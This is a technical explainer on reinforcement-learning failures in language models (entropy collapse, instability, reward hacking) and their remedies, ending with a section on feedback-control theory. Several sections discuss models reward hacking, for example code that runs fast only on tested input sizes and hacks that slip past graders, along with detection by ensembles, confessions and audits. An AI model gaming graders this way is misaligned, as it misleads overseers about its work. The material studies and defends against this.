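This is better evidence than Verma's, because the rule was tested on new failures and on healthy runs. But one false alarm in 11 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 40 per cent. The rule also depends on a prediction score that most agents do not have. It does not cover a different collapse that Wang saw in larger agents, whose episodes ended before the limit.

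Abahana tried to predict hacking on individual prompts from measurements taken before each transition, such as both judges' scores, answer length and KL. The model ranked a transition with a hack above one without 82 per cent of the time. In a test set of 576 transitions, it caught about 30 of the 38 hacks (79 per cent) but also raised about 150 false alarms, so only one in six of its warnings was correct. The test set shared prompts and runs with the training data, so the model may do worse on new ones. A higher KL slightly lowered the predicted risk, contrary to the usual expectation, but correlations between the measurements make individual effects hard to interpret.

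### False diagnoses

Rounding errors may produce a training curve that looks like a learning failure. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to operate simulated apps using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that gives rare tokens more room to increase in probability. Entropy collapsed, which would normally suggest that DAPO had failed to preserve variety. But when they switched to a more precise 16-bit format and stopped rounding the log-probabilities before computing probability ratios, entropy rose rapidly with the same algorithm.

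Near a log-probability of −5, the common format, BF16, can only represent values about 0.03 apart, so any change in a token's probability appears as a multiple of roughly 3 per cent. The other format, FP16, has steps of about 0.004. Petrenko and colleagues conclude that some of the entropy collapses in earlier research may have been artefacts of such coarse rounding. Entropy can also fall with exact arithmetic, so not every collapse is an artefact. Conversely, Verma traced one set of invalid numbers that looked like a precision problem to an error in how the program masked its data.

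Errors in testing can look like reward hacking. If the program formats prompts differently in training and in the held-out test, the reward rises while the test score falls. Verma checks for this by counting badly formatted answers. If they are common in the test and absent in training, the difference in prompt formatting is the likely cause.

Averaging over runs can hide the failure. In one experiment, Wang trained three copies of an eight-billion-parameter model directly on correct predictions, instead of rewarding them for predicting well. Two copies ended with no successes and the third succeeded on 85 per cent of tasks. The average was 28 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for ordinary training. A reader who saw only those two figures would think the method mediocre and would not know that it works very well in some runs and fails completely in others.

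Small test sets produce differences that are not there. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model with a true accuracy of 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error on a test score is ±16.3 percentage points with 36 questions and ±4.4 points with 500. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7 per cent on a test of about 36 questions and 55.6 per cent on a later test with 500. A team that picks the best of several checkpoints on the small test will tend to pick one whose score was raised by chance, and may then mistake a lower score on a later test for a collapse.

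A larger test does not remove the variation between training runs. In Verma's experience, the scores of runs that differ only in their random seed have a standard deviation of about 5 points. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between two methods would require about 16 runs of each, and a difference of 2 points would require nearly 100 of each. The test procedure also matters. Two evaluations of the same checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, and Verma has not found out why.

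### Tests that change one thing

When the curves are ambiguous, an intervention can help distinguish between failures if each would produce a different result. The table lists the expected result under each failure. These expectations follow from the mechanisms, and experiments have tested only some of them.

| Test | Premature convergence | Reward hacking | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore saved answers with a different grader | Both graders show a plateau | The graders disagree about the improvement | Both graders show the swings or the drop |
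| Sample many more answers | Rare answers turn up that score higher on the same reward | The top-scoring answers are hacks | Little change, unless noise was the cause |
| Lower the step size | The plateau remains | The hack appears later | The swings shrink or stop |
| Restart from an earlier checkpoint with a new random seed | The policy may settle on a different solution | The hack tends to return | The failure tends to return, perhaps at another step |

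The first two tests take little compute because they need no further training. Rescoring works best with several graders, since a new grader has its own flaws and may share some with the old one. If two graders score an answer differently, a person has to read it.

Wider sampling must draw enough samples to catch rare solutions. If the model writes a full solution once in a thousand attempts, eight samples will almost never include one, but 3,000 samples will include at least one 95 per cent of the time. If full solutions appear and score higher than the usual answers, the model can solve the task and training has failed to reinforce the solution. If none appear, the model may be unable to solve the task.

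The effects of widening the sampling during training are harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues raised entropy for 500 steps without raising the final plateau, which suggests that low entropy was not the whole problem. Wang's agents collapsed with groups of 4, 8 and 16 rollouts per task, so having too few rollouts was not the cause. In the label-free experiments of *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, a higher sampling temperature made collapse more likely. The model's own answers determine the reward in those experiments, so changing the sampling also changes how answers are graded.

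Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of step size by cutting it from one millionth to one ten-millionth. The mismatch between the two programs stayed small and the collapse did not occur. However, a smaller step size can merely postpone a failure, so a collapse at step 300 might instead happen at step 3,000. Zhang and colleagues argue against this explanation because the slower run did not follow the same pattern over more steps. It had a sudden surge at around step 1,500, whereas the original run had climbed steadily before collapsing.

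Success with smaller steps doesn't prove that the loss was too sharp, because smaller steps also average out noise. Covering the same distance with steps a tenth as long takes ten times as many steps, so independent random errors add up to 0.1 × √10, or about a third, of their former size. To show that curvature caused the failure, one would also have to measure the sharpness.

Swapping the grader can test for a faulty reward, but the fault may lie in how the training method uses the reward. The collapse of Wang's agents seemed to show that rewarding predictions is harmful. Wang found that cutting the prediction reward tenfold did not prevent the collapse, but this does not show that the prediction reward was harmless, because GRPO had cancelled the cut. When every rollout in a group fails, the small prediction rewards are almost the only difference between them. GRPO subtracts the group's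 average and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0, 0.02 and 0.04 become −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and so do rewards of 0, 0.002 and 0.004.

Wang therefore kept the prediction reward and removed only the division. The final success rate was 51.6 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent when the division was in place. Agents that never received the extra reward reached a similar 49.5 per cent. In another run, Wang kept the division but replaced the prediction reward with random values that had the same spread and that the agent could not influence. Success fell to 23.4 per cent, but the agent did not collapse. The collapse therefore required both the amplification and a reward that the agent could exploit.

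A restart helps to separate bad luck from a lasting cause. If a run fails again with a new seed and different data, the objective or the settings are more likely to be at fault than one bad batch. Zhang and colleagues got similar evidence by training on a quarter of their data. The collapse came somewhat later than with the full set, so more frequent repetition of the same problems was not what brought it on. (Some methods also return to an earlier checkpoint automatically when entropy falls, which is a remedy and identifies no cause.)

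The restart has to begin before the damage. Wang removed the division from one run 70 steps after it had collapsed. The exaggerated advantages disappeared, but the agent failed every task in all 11 evaluations that followed. Entropy had also recovered after the collapse, so the policy looked healthy by that measure. Anyone who tested the change only at that point would have wrongly ruled out the division as the cause.

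## What keeps a learner from settling too early?

A learner is less likely to settle early if rare, successful answers can become common before an easier answer displaces them. Most remedies therefore slow the loss of entropy or reward new kinds of answer. But if the reward favours a hack, a learner that explores more will only find the hack sooner. The remedy then has to change the reward or limit how strongly training optimises for it.

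### Five versions of one search agent

Verma's search agent, a four-billion-parameter model that answers questions by looking up text, went through five versions before its entropy stopped collapsing.

| Version | Remedy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | None | Fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps |
| v2 and v3 | Entropy bonus | Collapsed with a small bonus, exploded with a large one |
| v4 | Clip-Higher | Collapsed later |
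| v5 | Clip-Cov, with Clip-Higher's setting kept | Swung less and less, and drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64 by step 750 |

Nothing crashed in v1, but the agent settled on its habitual queries and first guesses, and further training only narrowed the policy more.

The entropy bonus in v2 and v3 rewarded the model for staying uncertain. A small bonus was too weak to offset the reinforcement of common answers, while a large one made the model spread its probability so widely that it produced noise. No setting in between worked, which Verma attributes to the bonus staying constant while the pressure it has to offset changes during training. A bonus that balances the pressure at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 and too strong at step 400.

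PPO and GRPO normally stop reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20 per cent in one round. Clip-Higher, which comes from DAPO, raises that ceiling to 28 per cent and leaves the limit on decreases at 20 per cent. The ceiling matters only for rarer tokens, since a token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by even 12 per cent. A token that starts at 1 per cent and reaches the ceiling ten times in a row ends at about 6 per cent under the old limit and 12 per cent under the new one. In v4, this gave good rare tokens more room to grow, but common tokens still gained most of the reinforcement, and entropy fell to the same level more slowly.

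Clip-Cov, a remedy from Cui and colleagues, acts on the few tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. In Verma's description, each token gets the value

(p − average p) × (A − average A)

where p is its probability and A its advantage. Training then cancels the update for the tokens with the highest values, at most two in every 10,000. In v5 a token also needed a value between 1 and 5.

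Verma explains Clip-Cov as a brake on choices the model already favours, but the lower bound of 1 suggests something slightly different. Suppose the average probability is 0.8 and the average advantage is zero. A token with a probability of 0.99 in a very successful rollout (A = +2) gets 0.19 × 2 = 0.38, which is too low to qualify. A token with a probability of 0.05 in a failed rollout (A = −2) gets −0.75 × −2 = 1.5, which is high enough. In this example Clip-Cov protects the rare token from being penalised and does not restrain the common one. Restraining common tokens or protecting rare ones would slow the loss of entropy.

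The evidence from these runs is limited. Verma logged only some points on the entropy curves and interpolated the rest, and v5's final accuracy is unresolved because two evaluations disagree. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another, but each set had only about 36 questions, so these gains amount to three and two more correct answers.

The versions are also a series of repairs, not a controlled comparison. When Verma later removed Clip-Cov and kept the agent's full reward, entropy did not collapse, but accuracy fluctuated and the agent did worse on questions that need several searches. Clip-Cov may therefore have done more to stabilise learning than to maintain entropy. In a later run that used Clip-Cov, the agent's response length still collapsed.

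### Why an entropy bonus is hard to tune

An entropy bonus works well in robotics and games, where the learner chooses among few actions. But language models can generate an enormous number of different wrong answers, and a bonus for variety favours all of them.

The programming task shows the effect if it has one full solution with a reward of 1, one shortcut with a reward of 0.6 and a million different failures with a reward of 0. With an entropy bonus of weight α, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward/α). At α = 0.05, that policy writes the full solution 99.8 per cent of the time. At α = 0.1, it fails 98 per cent of the time, because each failure is unlikely but the million together far outweigh the one solution. A bonus well below the level at which failures take over may do little to hold back the shortcut during training.

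In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (ICLR 2026), Shen (2025) proved that an entropy bonus can do more harm when there are more possible outputs or when fewer of them are good. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, an ordinary bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when only a few were. Shen also proved that the length of the reward gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy, so a policy with almost no entropy has almost stopped learning.

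The problem gets worse as outputs get longer. If a bonus moves 0.1 per cent of the probability at each token to words that derail the argument, 60 per cent of 512-token answers will contain none of those words, but only 5 per cent of 3,000-token answers will. *TRE* (2026) reports that a strong bonus lowered performance by 64.1 per cent on outputs of 512 tokens, although it could help on short ones.

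Shen's remedy excludes the least likely tokens (a quarter to a third of the vocabulary) from the entropy calculation, so the entropy bonus spreads probability only over plausible continuations. It also raises the bonus's weight when entropy falls below a chosen range and lowers it when entropy rises above that range. The table compares this method with GRPO and an ordinary fixed bonus. The first figure in each cell is for a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model and the second is for a reasoning model of the same size.

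| Method | Average over six maths tests (%) | GPU-hours to match GRPO's best | GPU-hours to its own best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0 / 61.6 | 57 / 237 | 57 / 237 |
| Ordinary bonus | 45.2 / 62.5 | 49 / 215 | 52 / 238 |
| Shen's bonus | 46.8 / 64.4 | 35 / 186 | 69 / 275 |

The ordinary, fixed entropy bonus helped almost not at all. In the maths model's run, entropy under this bonus began to swing widely after about 175 steps, much as Verma would predict, and scores levelled off at the same time. The new bonus did better, but the gains are small, and Shen picked each method's best checkpoint by its score on the same tests used to compare them. In a separate comparison, the main effect of adjusting the bonus's weight automatically was to stop answers from growing long and repetitive. Scores were no higher than with a constant weight.

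*SCOPE-RL* (2025) found that raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often, did not prevent collapse under GRPO. Reinforcing successful answers sampled at a high temperature raised entropy, but penalising failed ones lowered it, which fits the covariance formula's prediction for rare answers. SCOPE-RL therefore uses only the successful high-temperature answers as an extra training signal. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* traced most of the collapse to tokens with a positive advantage, so it changes the weight of all such tokens instead.

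### When more entropy helps

Petrenko and colleagues give the strongest evidence that preserving entropy can help. They trained Qwen3 models on competition maths and on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, and repeated each experiment with several random seeds. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90 per cent of their entropy, while methods that kept entropy steady ended with higher test scores. A run's total entropy over training was more informative than its entropy at the end.

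Clip-Higher did better here than in Verma's v4, and sometimes too well. With a 32-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, entropy rose out of control. Rounding may account for part of the contrast, since coarse number formats cancel the extra room that Clip-Higher gives to rare tokens. Petrenko and colleagues then made the ceiling adjustable. After each round it rises by 5 per cent if entropy is below its starting value and falls by 5 per cent if entropy is above it, always staying between 0.20 and 0.32. (*EntroPIC* (2025) applies proportional-integral control, a standard engineering method, to the same problem.)

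They also found a cause of the collapse that can be fixed without a bonus. GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch of rollouts, which amplifies the collapse. RLOO, in the form they tested, makes one update and then collects new rollouts. With more precise arithmetic, RLOO reached the best scores, 79 per cent on AppWorld's normal test and 71 per cent on the harder one. Making only one update per batch is slower, because the rollout and training machines have to wait for each other.

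A benefit of keeping entropy may appear only when a model is later trained on another task. Petrenko and colleagues trained models on maths and then on AppWorld. The model that had lost its entropy under GRPO learned much less on AppWorld than one that had kept it. The same happened when AppWorld came first and maths second.

These results seem to conflict with those of Jia and colleagues, whose 500-step bonuses did not raise the final plateau, and whose reward budgeting improved scores while entropy usually fell further. The tasks may explain the difference, since AppWorld required new behaviour, while Jia's team trained Qwen3-8B on maths. Petrenko and colleagues also found a weaker link between entropy and accuracy on maths. They suspect that Qwen3's developers had already trained it heavily for such problems, leaving little to discover.

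*Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training*, presented at ICML 2026, proposes choosing whether to raise or lower entropy by comparing the model's uncertainty on successful and failed answers. Raising entropy helps when the gap is large, and lowering it helps when the gap is small. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, a method that switches between the two raised the chance of at least one success in several attempts by 6.7 per cent on AIME24 and 17.52 per cent on puzzles. That measure rewards varied answers, so it does not show how much a single attempt improved.

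Exploration can also depend on a prompt's difficulty. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning*, add exploration only on hard prompts and use a stabiliser to stop entropy from growing without limit. They report a 37.9 per cent relative improvement over GRPO on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams.

### Agents that act over many turns

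Tasks with dozens of turns are harder to control because the same parameters produce every turn. In *EPO*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave early turns a larger entropy bonus to encourage exploration early in each episode and certainty later, but the entropy curves for early and late turns barely changed. In their PPO runs, entropy swung violently rather than collapsing steadily, while the reward stayed flat.

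Xu and colleagues therefore penalise tokens whose entropy falls outside a set range around the average entropy of all earlier training steps. If the average is 0.5 and the range is 80 to 120 per cent of it, a token incurs a penalty when its entropy is below 0.4 or above 0.6. They combine this penalty with an ordinary entropy bonus.

On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, adding the method to PPO raised average success on familiar kinds of task from 38.4 to 96.8 per cent. Adding it to GRPO raised success only from 81.6 to 83.8 per cent. On ALFWorld, the method gained just 1.1 points over PPO but 12.5 over GRPO, and one of the other success scores for PPO fell from 95.8 to 85.4 per cent. The large gain over PPO on ScienceWorld therefore reflects how badly that PPO run went as much as it reflects the value of damping.

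Another approach is to let entropy fall until it does damage, then return to an earlier checkpoint. *Long-MDR* (October 2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter research agent on tasks with up to 75 tool calls. If entropy keeps falling and the score stays flat for several checks in a row, the program restores the model and optimiser state from the last checkpoint before the collapse. It also raises the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and cuts the step size from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

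Waiting for the trigger avoids disturbing early training, when the agent already explores a lot. It also wastes less time than continuing a dead run. Each step collected 512 rollouts, which took about 25 minutes on average after the first five steps, so five wasted steps take about two hours.

The team resumed training from step 20, and by step 25 entropy had recovered and the validation score had risen. But the agent was allowed 75 turns in that last validation, and the same checkpoint scored 42.3 per cent with 75 turns and 35.7 per cent with 50. The larger turn limit could explain some of the improvement over earlier scores. The bonus and the step size also changed together, so we can't tell from this run which of them mattered. Jia's team raised entropy from the start of training, not from a checkpoint just before a collapse, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

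### Annealing, restarts and niching

Older search methods deal with the same trap in three different ways.

Simulated annealing accepts some changes that make a solution worse. At each step, the algorithm tries a random change and keeps it if the score improves. Otherwise it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where Δ is the loss in score and T is a "temperature" that falls over time. A change that lowers the score by 0.4 has a 45 per cent chance of acceptance at T = 0.5 but only a 0.03 per cent chance at T = 0.05. The search can therefore escape a mediocre solution early on by passing through worse ones, and it settles later. A slow enough cooling schedule finds the best solution with near certainty, but a schedule with that guarantee is far too slow for most practical uses.

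An entropy bonus with a falling weight is a similar method. In *Entropy Scheduling in Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2026) liken entropy to the learning rate, schedule it over a run, and report consistent gains across models and algorithms. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) steers entropy along a falling curve without a bonus. It does this by filtering rollouts, since leaving out some of the successful ones can keep entropy level or even raise it.

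Restarts rely on luck. If one run in five finds the good solution, ten independent runs have an 89 per cent chance of finding it at least once, but they use ten times the computation. Restarts don't help when every run settles on the same poor solution for the same reason.

Niching, a technique from evolutionary computation, protects minorities within a population. One form makes similar candidates share their score. Suppose 49 of 50 programs take a shortcut that scores 0.6 and one is a full solution that scores 1. After sharing, each shortcut scores about 0.012 and the full solution still scores 1, so it gets most of the offspring. The two kinds balance at about 31 full solutions and 19 shortcuts. The drawback is that the worse solutions stay in the population unless the sharing ends.

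### Novelty search

Niching still uses the score, but novelty search ignores it and rewards candidates for behaving differently from those already seen. This makes sense when the score is deceptive. In a maze, a robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit may get stuck in a dead end right beside the exit, while a robot rewarded for reaching new places eventually finds the way round. *Evolve to Inspire* (2025) credits Lehman and Stanley with showing in 2011 that such a search can outperform one that follows the objective. They later added competition among similar candidates, so that each kind of behaviour also improves. Searching for both variety and performance in this way became known as quality-diversity search.

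Unlike a maze, which has a limited number of places to explore, a maths proof can be wrong in unlimited new ways, so *ExTra* (2026) rewards language models for novelty only among correct answers. It stores numerical summaries of earlier answers to each problem and gives a correct answer a bonus for differing from them. It adds the bonus after GRPO has normalised the task rewards, because adding it earlier would distort them. If no answer is correct, none earns the bonus, so ExTra handles the hardest problems separately by regenerating answers from partial ones.

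*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested MoDA, a quality-diversity method that trains a language model to give different kinds of answer to the same request. The table shows scores on NoveltyBench, which measures both the variety and quality of answers.

| Model | Variety, before and after | Quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 2.36 → 4.19 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 2.67 → 7.63 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
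| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.04 → 3.75 | 4.80 → 6.17 |

In two of the three cases the model became both more varied and better. In the third, with reasoning on, variety rose most, nearly tripling, but quality fell by almost a third. DivPO, a rival method, gained much less variety in that setting (3.12) but kept quality at 5.06.

### When exploration finds the hack

If a hack scores higher than honest work, a novelty bonus for "correct" answers also rewards new hacks that pass the check. Early stopping, penalties on large gradients, and restricting updates to directions seen in clean runs can all delay reward hacking, but the hack still scores higher. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the last of these methods in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

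Better grading addresses the cause. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger judge gave far fewer false credits, though it could not make up for faults that the rubric didn't cover. *IR³* (2026) tries to repair a learned reward directly by splitting it into a part that reflects quality and a part that reflects features prone to hacking. Training can then ignore the second part, subtract it, or cap it with a penalty that grows whenever the cap is exceeded. The difficulty is separating the two parts. If long answers are sometimes padded and sometimes thorough, subtracting the credit for length penalises both.

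Another option is to use several reward models and trust a score only if they agree. Suppose three models give a hack 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 and an honest answer 0.6, 0.7 and 0.65. The average slightly favours the hack, but the lowest score favours the honest answer by 0.6 to 0.2. This method depends on the models making different mistakes. If each of five models independently has a 10 per cent chance of overrating a hack, all five do so once in 100,000 cases. If they learned the same bias from the same data, all five may do so once in ten cases. Consistent with this, a 2024 paper listed in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) states in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Using five models also takes roughly five times the scoring work on every rollout.

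*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead penalises unusual answers when choosing the best of several samples, on the grounds that a reward model is reliable only on answers like those the language model typically gives. If an odd answer scores 2.0 with an uncertainty of 1.5, and an ordinary one scores 1.2 with an uncertainty of 0.2, subtracting the uncertainty leaves 0.5 and 1.0, so the ordinary answer is chosen.

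A penalty on unusual answers does the opposite of a novelty bonus, so the two remedies conflict. The full solution in the programming task was as rare as any hack, and the penalty would have discouraged it too. The penalty suits an unreliable grader and the bonus a reliable one, so a team can't safely choose between them without knowing which kind of grader it has.

### Quantilisation

Quantilisation limits how hard a system optimises. A quantiliser takes the answers that a trusted reference policy would give, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of picking the highest-scoring one. With q = 1 per cent, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

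That guarantees a limit on how often the quantiliser hacks, however flawed the grader is. If the reference policy hacks once in 10,000 answers, the quantiliser hacks at most once in 100. By comparison, a batch of 22,000 samples from the reference policy would include at least one hack 89 per cent of the time, and a grader that overrates hacks would then select one as the best.

The limit also applies to good answers, so a full solution that the reference policy writes once in 1,000 attempts can reach a probability of at most 10 per cent, however well it scores. The guarantee also requires a reference policy that rarely does harm. It covers whole rollouts, and if a system quantilised each of two successive decisions separately, a harmful pair of choices could become 10,000 times as likely. Developers have not widely adopted the method. They would have to give up much of the gain from reinforcement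 learning, and they would still have to choose q without knowing how common the undetected hacks are.

### Appeals, confessions and audits

Other proposals treat grading as an institution in which several parties check one another. The complete system is speculative and untested, but each part addresses a known weakness.

A right of appeal would let a model that faces an impossible task stop and report the fault, with evidence that a checker can confirm, such as the name of a missing file. To discourage frivolous appeals, designers also have the model state the probability that its appeal will succeed, and penalise it by the squared difference between that number and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an appeal has a 30 per cent chance, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.3 and 0.57 for stating 0.9, so the model does best by giving its honest estimate. The designers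 must also penalise missed appeals, which they can detect, for instance, by planting tasks they know to be impossible. Otherwise the model can avoid any penalty by never appealing.

If a grader uses a fixed set of tests, a model can learn to write programs that do well only on those tests, such as code that runs fast on the tested input sizes and slowly on all others. An adversarial grader would write new tests in response to what the model submits and keep an archive of past hacks. But it could become too adversarial and fail sound work because of strained readings of the task, so the model would also need a way to appeal its grades.

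OpenAI has worked on confessions, in which a model reports any cheating after it finishes a task and earns a separate reward for an accurate report. This reward must not affect how the model is trained on the task itself, or the model could learn to cheat so that it has something to confess. Comparing confessions with the grader's findings shows what each misses. When neither reports a hack, only a random audit can reveal one. If 3 per cent of such episodes conceal a hack, an audit of 100 finds at least one about 95 per cent of the time, provided the auditors can recognise it.

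Audits need more computing power and ultimately human time, so they can cover only a small share of episodes. They also depend on a final judge who can be wrong. If the model and all its graders develop the same blind spot, their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

The last proposal is to use the reinforcement-learning model only to generate training data for a new model, and never to deploy it. Each rollout would be labelled with its score and any hacking. The new model would learn to produce rollouts that match a given label, so users could ask for successful work without hacking, or for less than the maximum score. The labels are the weak point, because a hack that every grader missed would enter the data as honest work.

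## What does control theory say about gain, delay and stability?

A feedback loop becomes unstable when its corrections are too strong given the delay in its measurements. Engineers can build in a safety margin, but doing so reduces performance, and a controller that is optimal for its model may have almost no margin. Controllers that learn while they run can also settle on a wrong model, because their own actions stop producing the data that would show the model is wrong.

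### The parts of a feedback loop

A heater with a thermostat is a feedback loop. The owner chooses a set-point, say 20 °C. A sensor measures the room temperature, a controller subtracts the reading from the set-point to get the error, and an actuator (the heater) warms the room in response. Most industrial controllers are called PID controllers because they combine up to three responses to the error: proportional, integral and derivative.

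Proportional action sets the heater's power in proportion to the current error. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the room loses 100 watts for each degree above that, so holding the target of 20 °C takes 2,000 watts. A controller that supplies 400 watts per degree of error settles at 16 °C, where the 4-degree error produces the 1,600 watts the room loses. Raising the gain to 1,900 watts per degree brings the room to 19 °C, but no gain can hold it at 20 °C, because the error and the power would both be zero there.

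Integral action closes this gap by adding power in proportion to the error accumulated over time. The integral term keeps growing while the error lasts, so the loop can settle only at 20 °C, where the integral term supplies all 2,000 watts.

Derivative action responds to how fast the error is changing. If a controller cuts heating by 300 watts for each degree per hour of warming, a room warming by 2 degrees an hour gets 600 watts less, which reduces overshoot. But derivative action amplifies noise. If noise shifts the reading by 0.1 degrees in a minute, the controller calculates a rate of 6 degrees an hour and changes the power by 1,800 watts.

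Integral action has a fault called windup. Suppose a heater can supply at most 3,000 watts, and someone leaves a window open for ten hours. The heater runs at full power, but the room stays at 15 °C, 5 degrees below the target. If the integral term gains 100 watts for each degree-hour of error, it climbs from 2,000 to 7,000 watts, more than twice what the heater can deliver. After the window closes, the room must overshoot the target by at least 50 degree-hours, for example 5 degrees for ten hours, before the term returns to 2,000 watts. The usual remedy, anti-windup, stops the accumulation while the actuator is at its limit.

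None of this requires an accurate model of the room. The lecture *Stability, Robustness, Sensitivity Function* points out that simple controllers, typically PID, perform predictably even though engineers' models are only approximate.

### What delay does

The effect of delay is easiest to see in a loop that corrects a fixed fraction k of the error at each update, but uses a measurement that is d updates old:

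x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

Without delay, each update multiplies the error by 1 − k, where k is the gain, so the loop is stable for k between 0 and 2, as in gradient descent on a quadratic.

With a delay of one update and k = 1, the error runs 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and then repeats. When the error first reaches zero, the controller is still responding to the old reading of 1, so it pushes the error to −1. The general limit on k can be found from solutions in which the error is multiplied by a constant z at each update, which requires z² − z + k = 0. For k above ¼, the two values of z are complex numbers of size √k, so the error oscillates. The swings change by a factor of √k per update, so they shrink only if k is below 1.

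| Delay d | Stable for k below | Change in the error's size per update at k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Shrinks by 90% |
| 1 | 1 | Shrinks by about 5% |
| 2 | 0.618 | Grows by about 12% |

For a delay of d updates, the stability limit on the gain k is 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is about 0.15 at a delay of ten updates. A longer measurement delay therefore requires a smaller gain, which makes correction slower. Without delay, k = 1 removes the error in a single update, whereas with a delay of one update the fastest setting is k = 0.25, which roughly halves the error each time.

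The equation also describes gradient descent with out-of-date gradients, where k is the step size η times the sharpness. If each gradient is two updates old, the stability limit on sharpness falls from 2/η to 0.618/η.

### Margins and what they cost

An engineer rarely knows k exactly, because it depends on how strongly the actuator acts. The stability margin measures how wrong the estimate can be before the loop becomes unstable. With k = 0.5 and a delay of one update, the actuator could be almost twice as strong as expected and the loop would still be stable. The loop would also remain stable with one more update of delay, which lowers the limit on k to 0.618, but not with two more, which lower it to 0.445. For continuous systems, engineers usually express tolerance of delay as a phase margin, which is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees of a 360-degree cycle.

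Speed trades off against stability margin even without delay. Setting k = 1 corrects the error fastest, but the loop fails if the actuator is twice as strong as expected. Setting k = 0.5 only halves the error with each update, but the loop remains stable as long as the actuator is less than four times as strong as expected.

Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found a more general limit. The sensitivity S(ω) of a loop is the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω with feedback, divided by its effect without feedback. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that feedback removes nine-tenths of the disturbance, and a sensitivity of 2 means that feedback doubles it. Bode's integral is

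∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the growth rates of the unstable motions)

The right-hand side is zero if the system is stable without feedback. The conditions are that the closed loop is stable and that the loop's response falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies (Frazzoli, 2011, *Bode Integral*).

The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts, so improvement at some frequencies makes performance worse at others. In *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) calls this a conservation law and the conserved quantity "dirt", which a designer can move between frequencies but not eliminate. Suppose a controller cuts all disturbances below 3 radians per second to a tenth of their size. The logarithm then has a negative area of 3 × ln 10, or about 6.9, which an equal positive area at higher frequencies must offset. If that area is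 spread evenly between 3 and 40 radians per second, disturbances there are amplified by a factor of 1.2. If it has to fit between 3 and 10, the factor is 2.7.

A designer can't spread the increase in sensitivity thinly over all higher frequencies, because real hardware behaves as designed only up to a certain frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. Delays, slow actuators and bending structures all lower it. Stein's example is a stick balanced on a hand. The shorter the stick, the faster it falls, and a person can control it well only up to about two cycles per second. Bode's integral gives the smallest possible peak sensitivity, which the person reaches by spreading the increase evenly below that frequency.

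| Length of stick | Growth rate of a tilt (per second) | Smallest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 30 cm | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 10 cm | 9.9 | 12 |

Neither skill nor a better design method can improve on these figures. Stein's main case is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its pitch errors grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling about every 0.12 seconds, and its structure and computers limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. Under these conditions, the integral allows a phase margin of about 35 degrees, but the military standard required 45. Several teams used automated design tools to look for an acceptable controller and learned only late in the project that none could exist. The aircraft flew because it received an exemption from the standard.

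### Optimal and fragile

A controller can also lack a stability margin that the hardware would have allowed, because its designers optimised for something else. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller estimates a system's state from noisy measurements, then chooses the correction that minimises a weighted sum of squared error and squared effort. A controller that minimises the same sum but measures the whole state directly has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, and it stays stable if its gain falls to just over half its design value or rises without limit. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margins are guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the state.

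Doyle proved this with one small example. The designer assumes that the actuator has a strength of 1, but its true strength is m. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the weight on errors relative to effort, and σ is the strength of the noise that disturbs the system. As the design puts more weight on errors, a smaller mistake about the actuator's strength is enough to make the loop unstable. When q and σ are both 1, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 5.6 per cent stronger than expected. When both are 100, the figure is 0.7 per cent, and when both are 10,000, it is 0.01 per cent.

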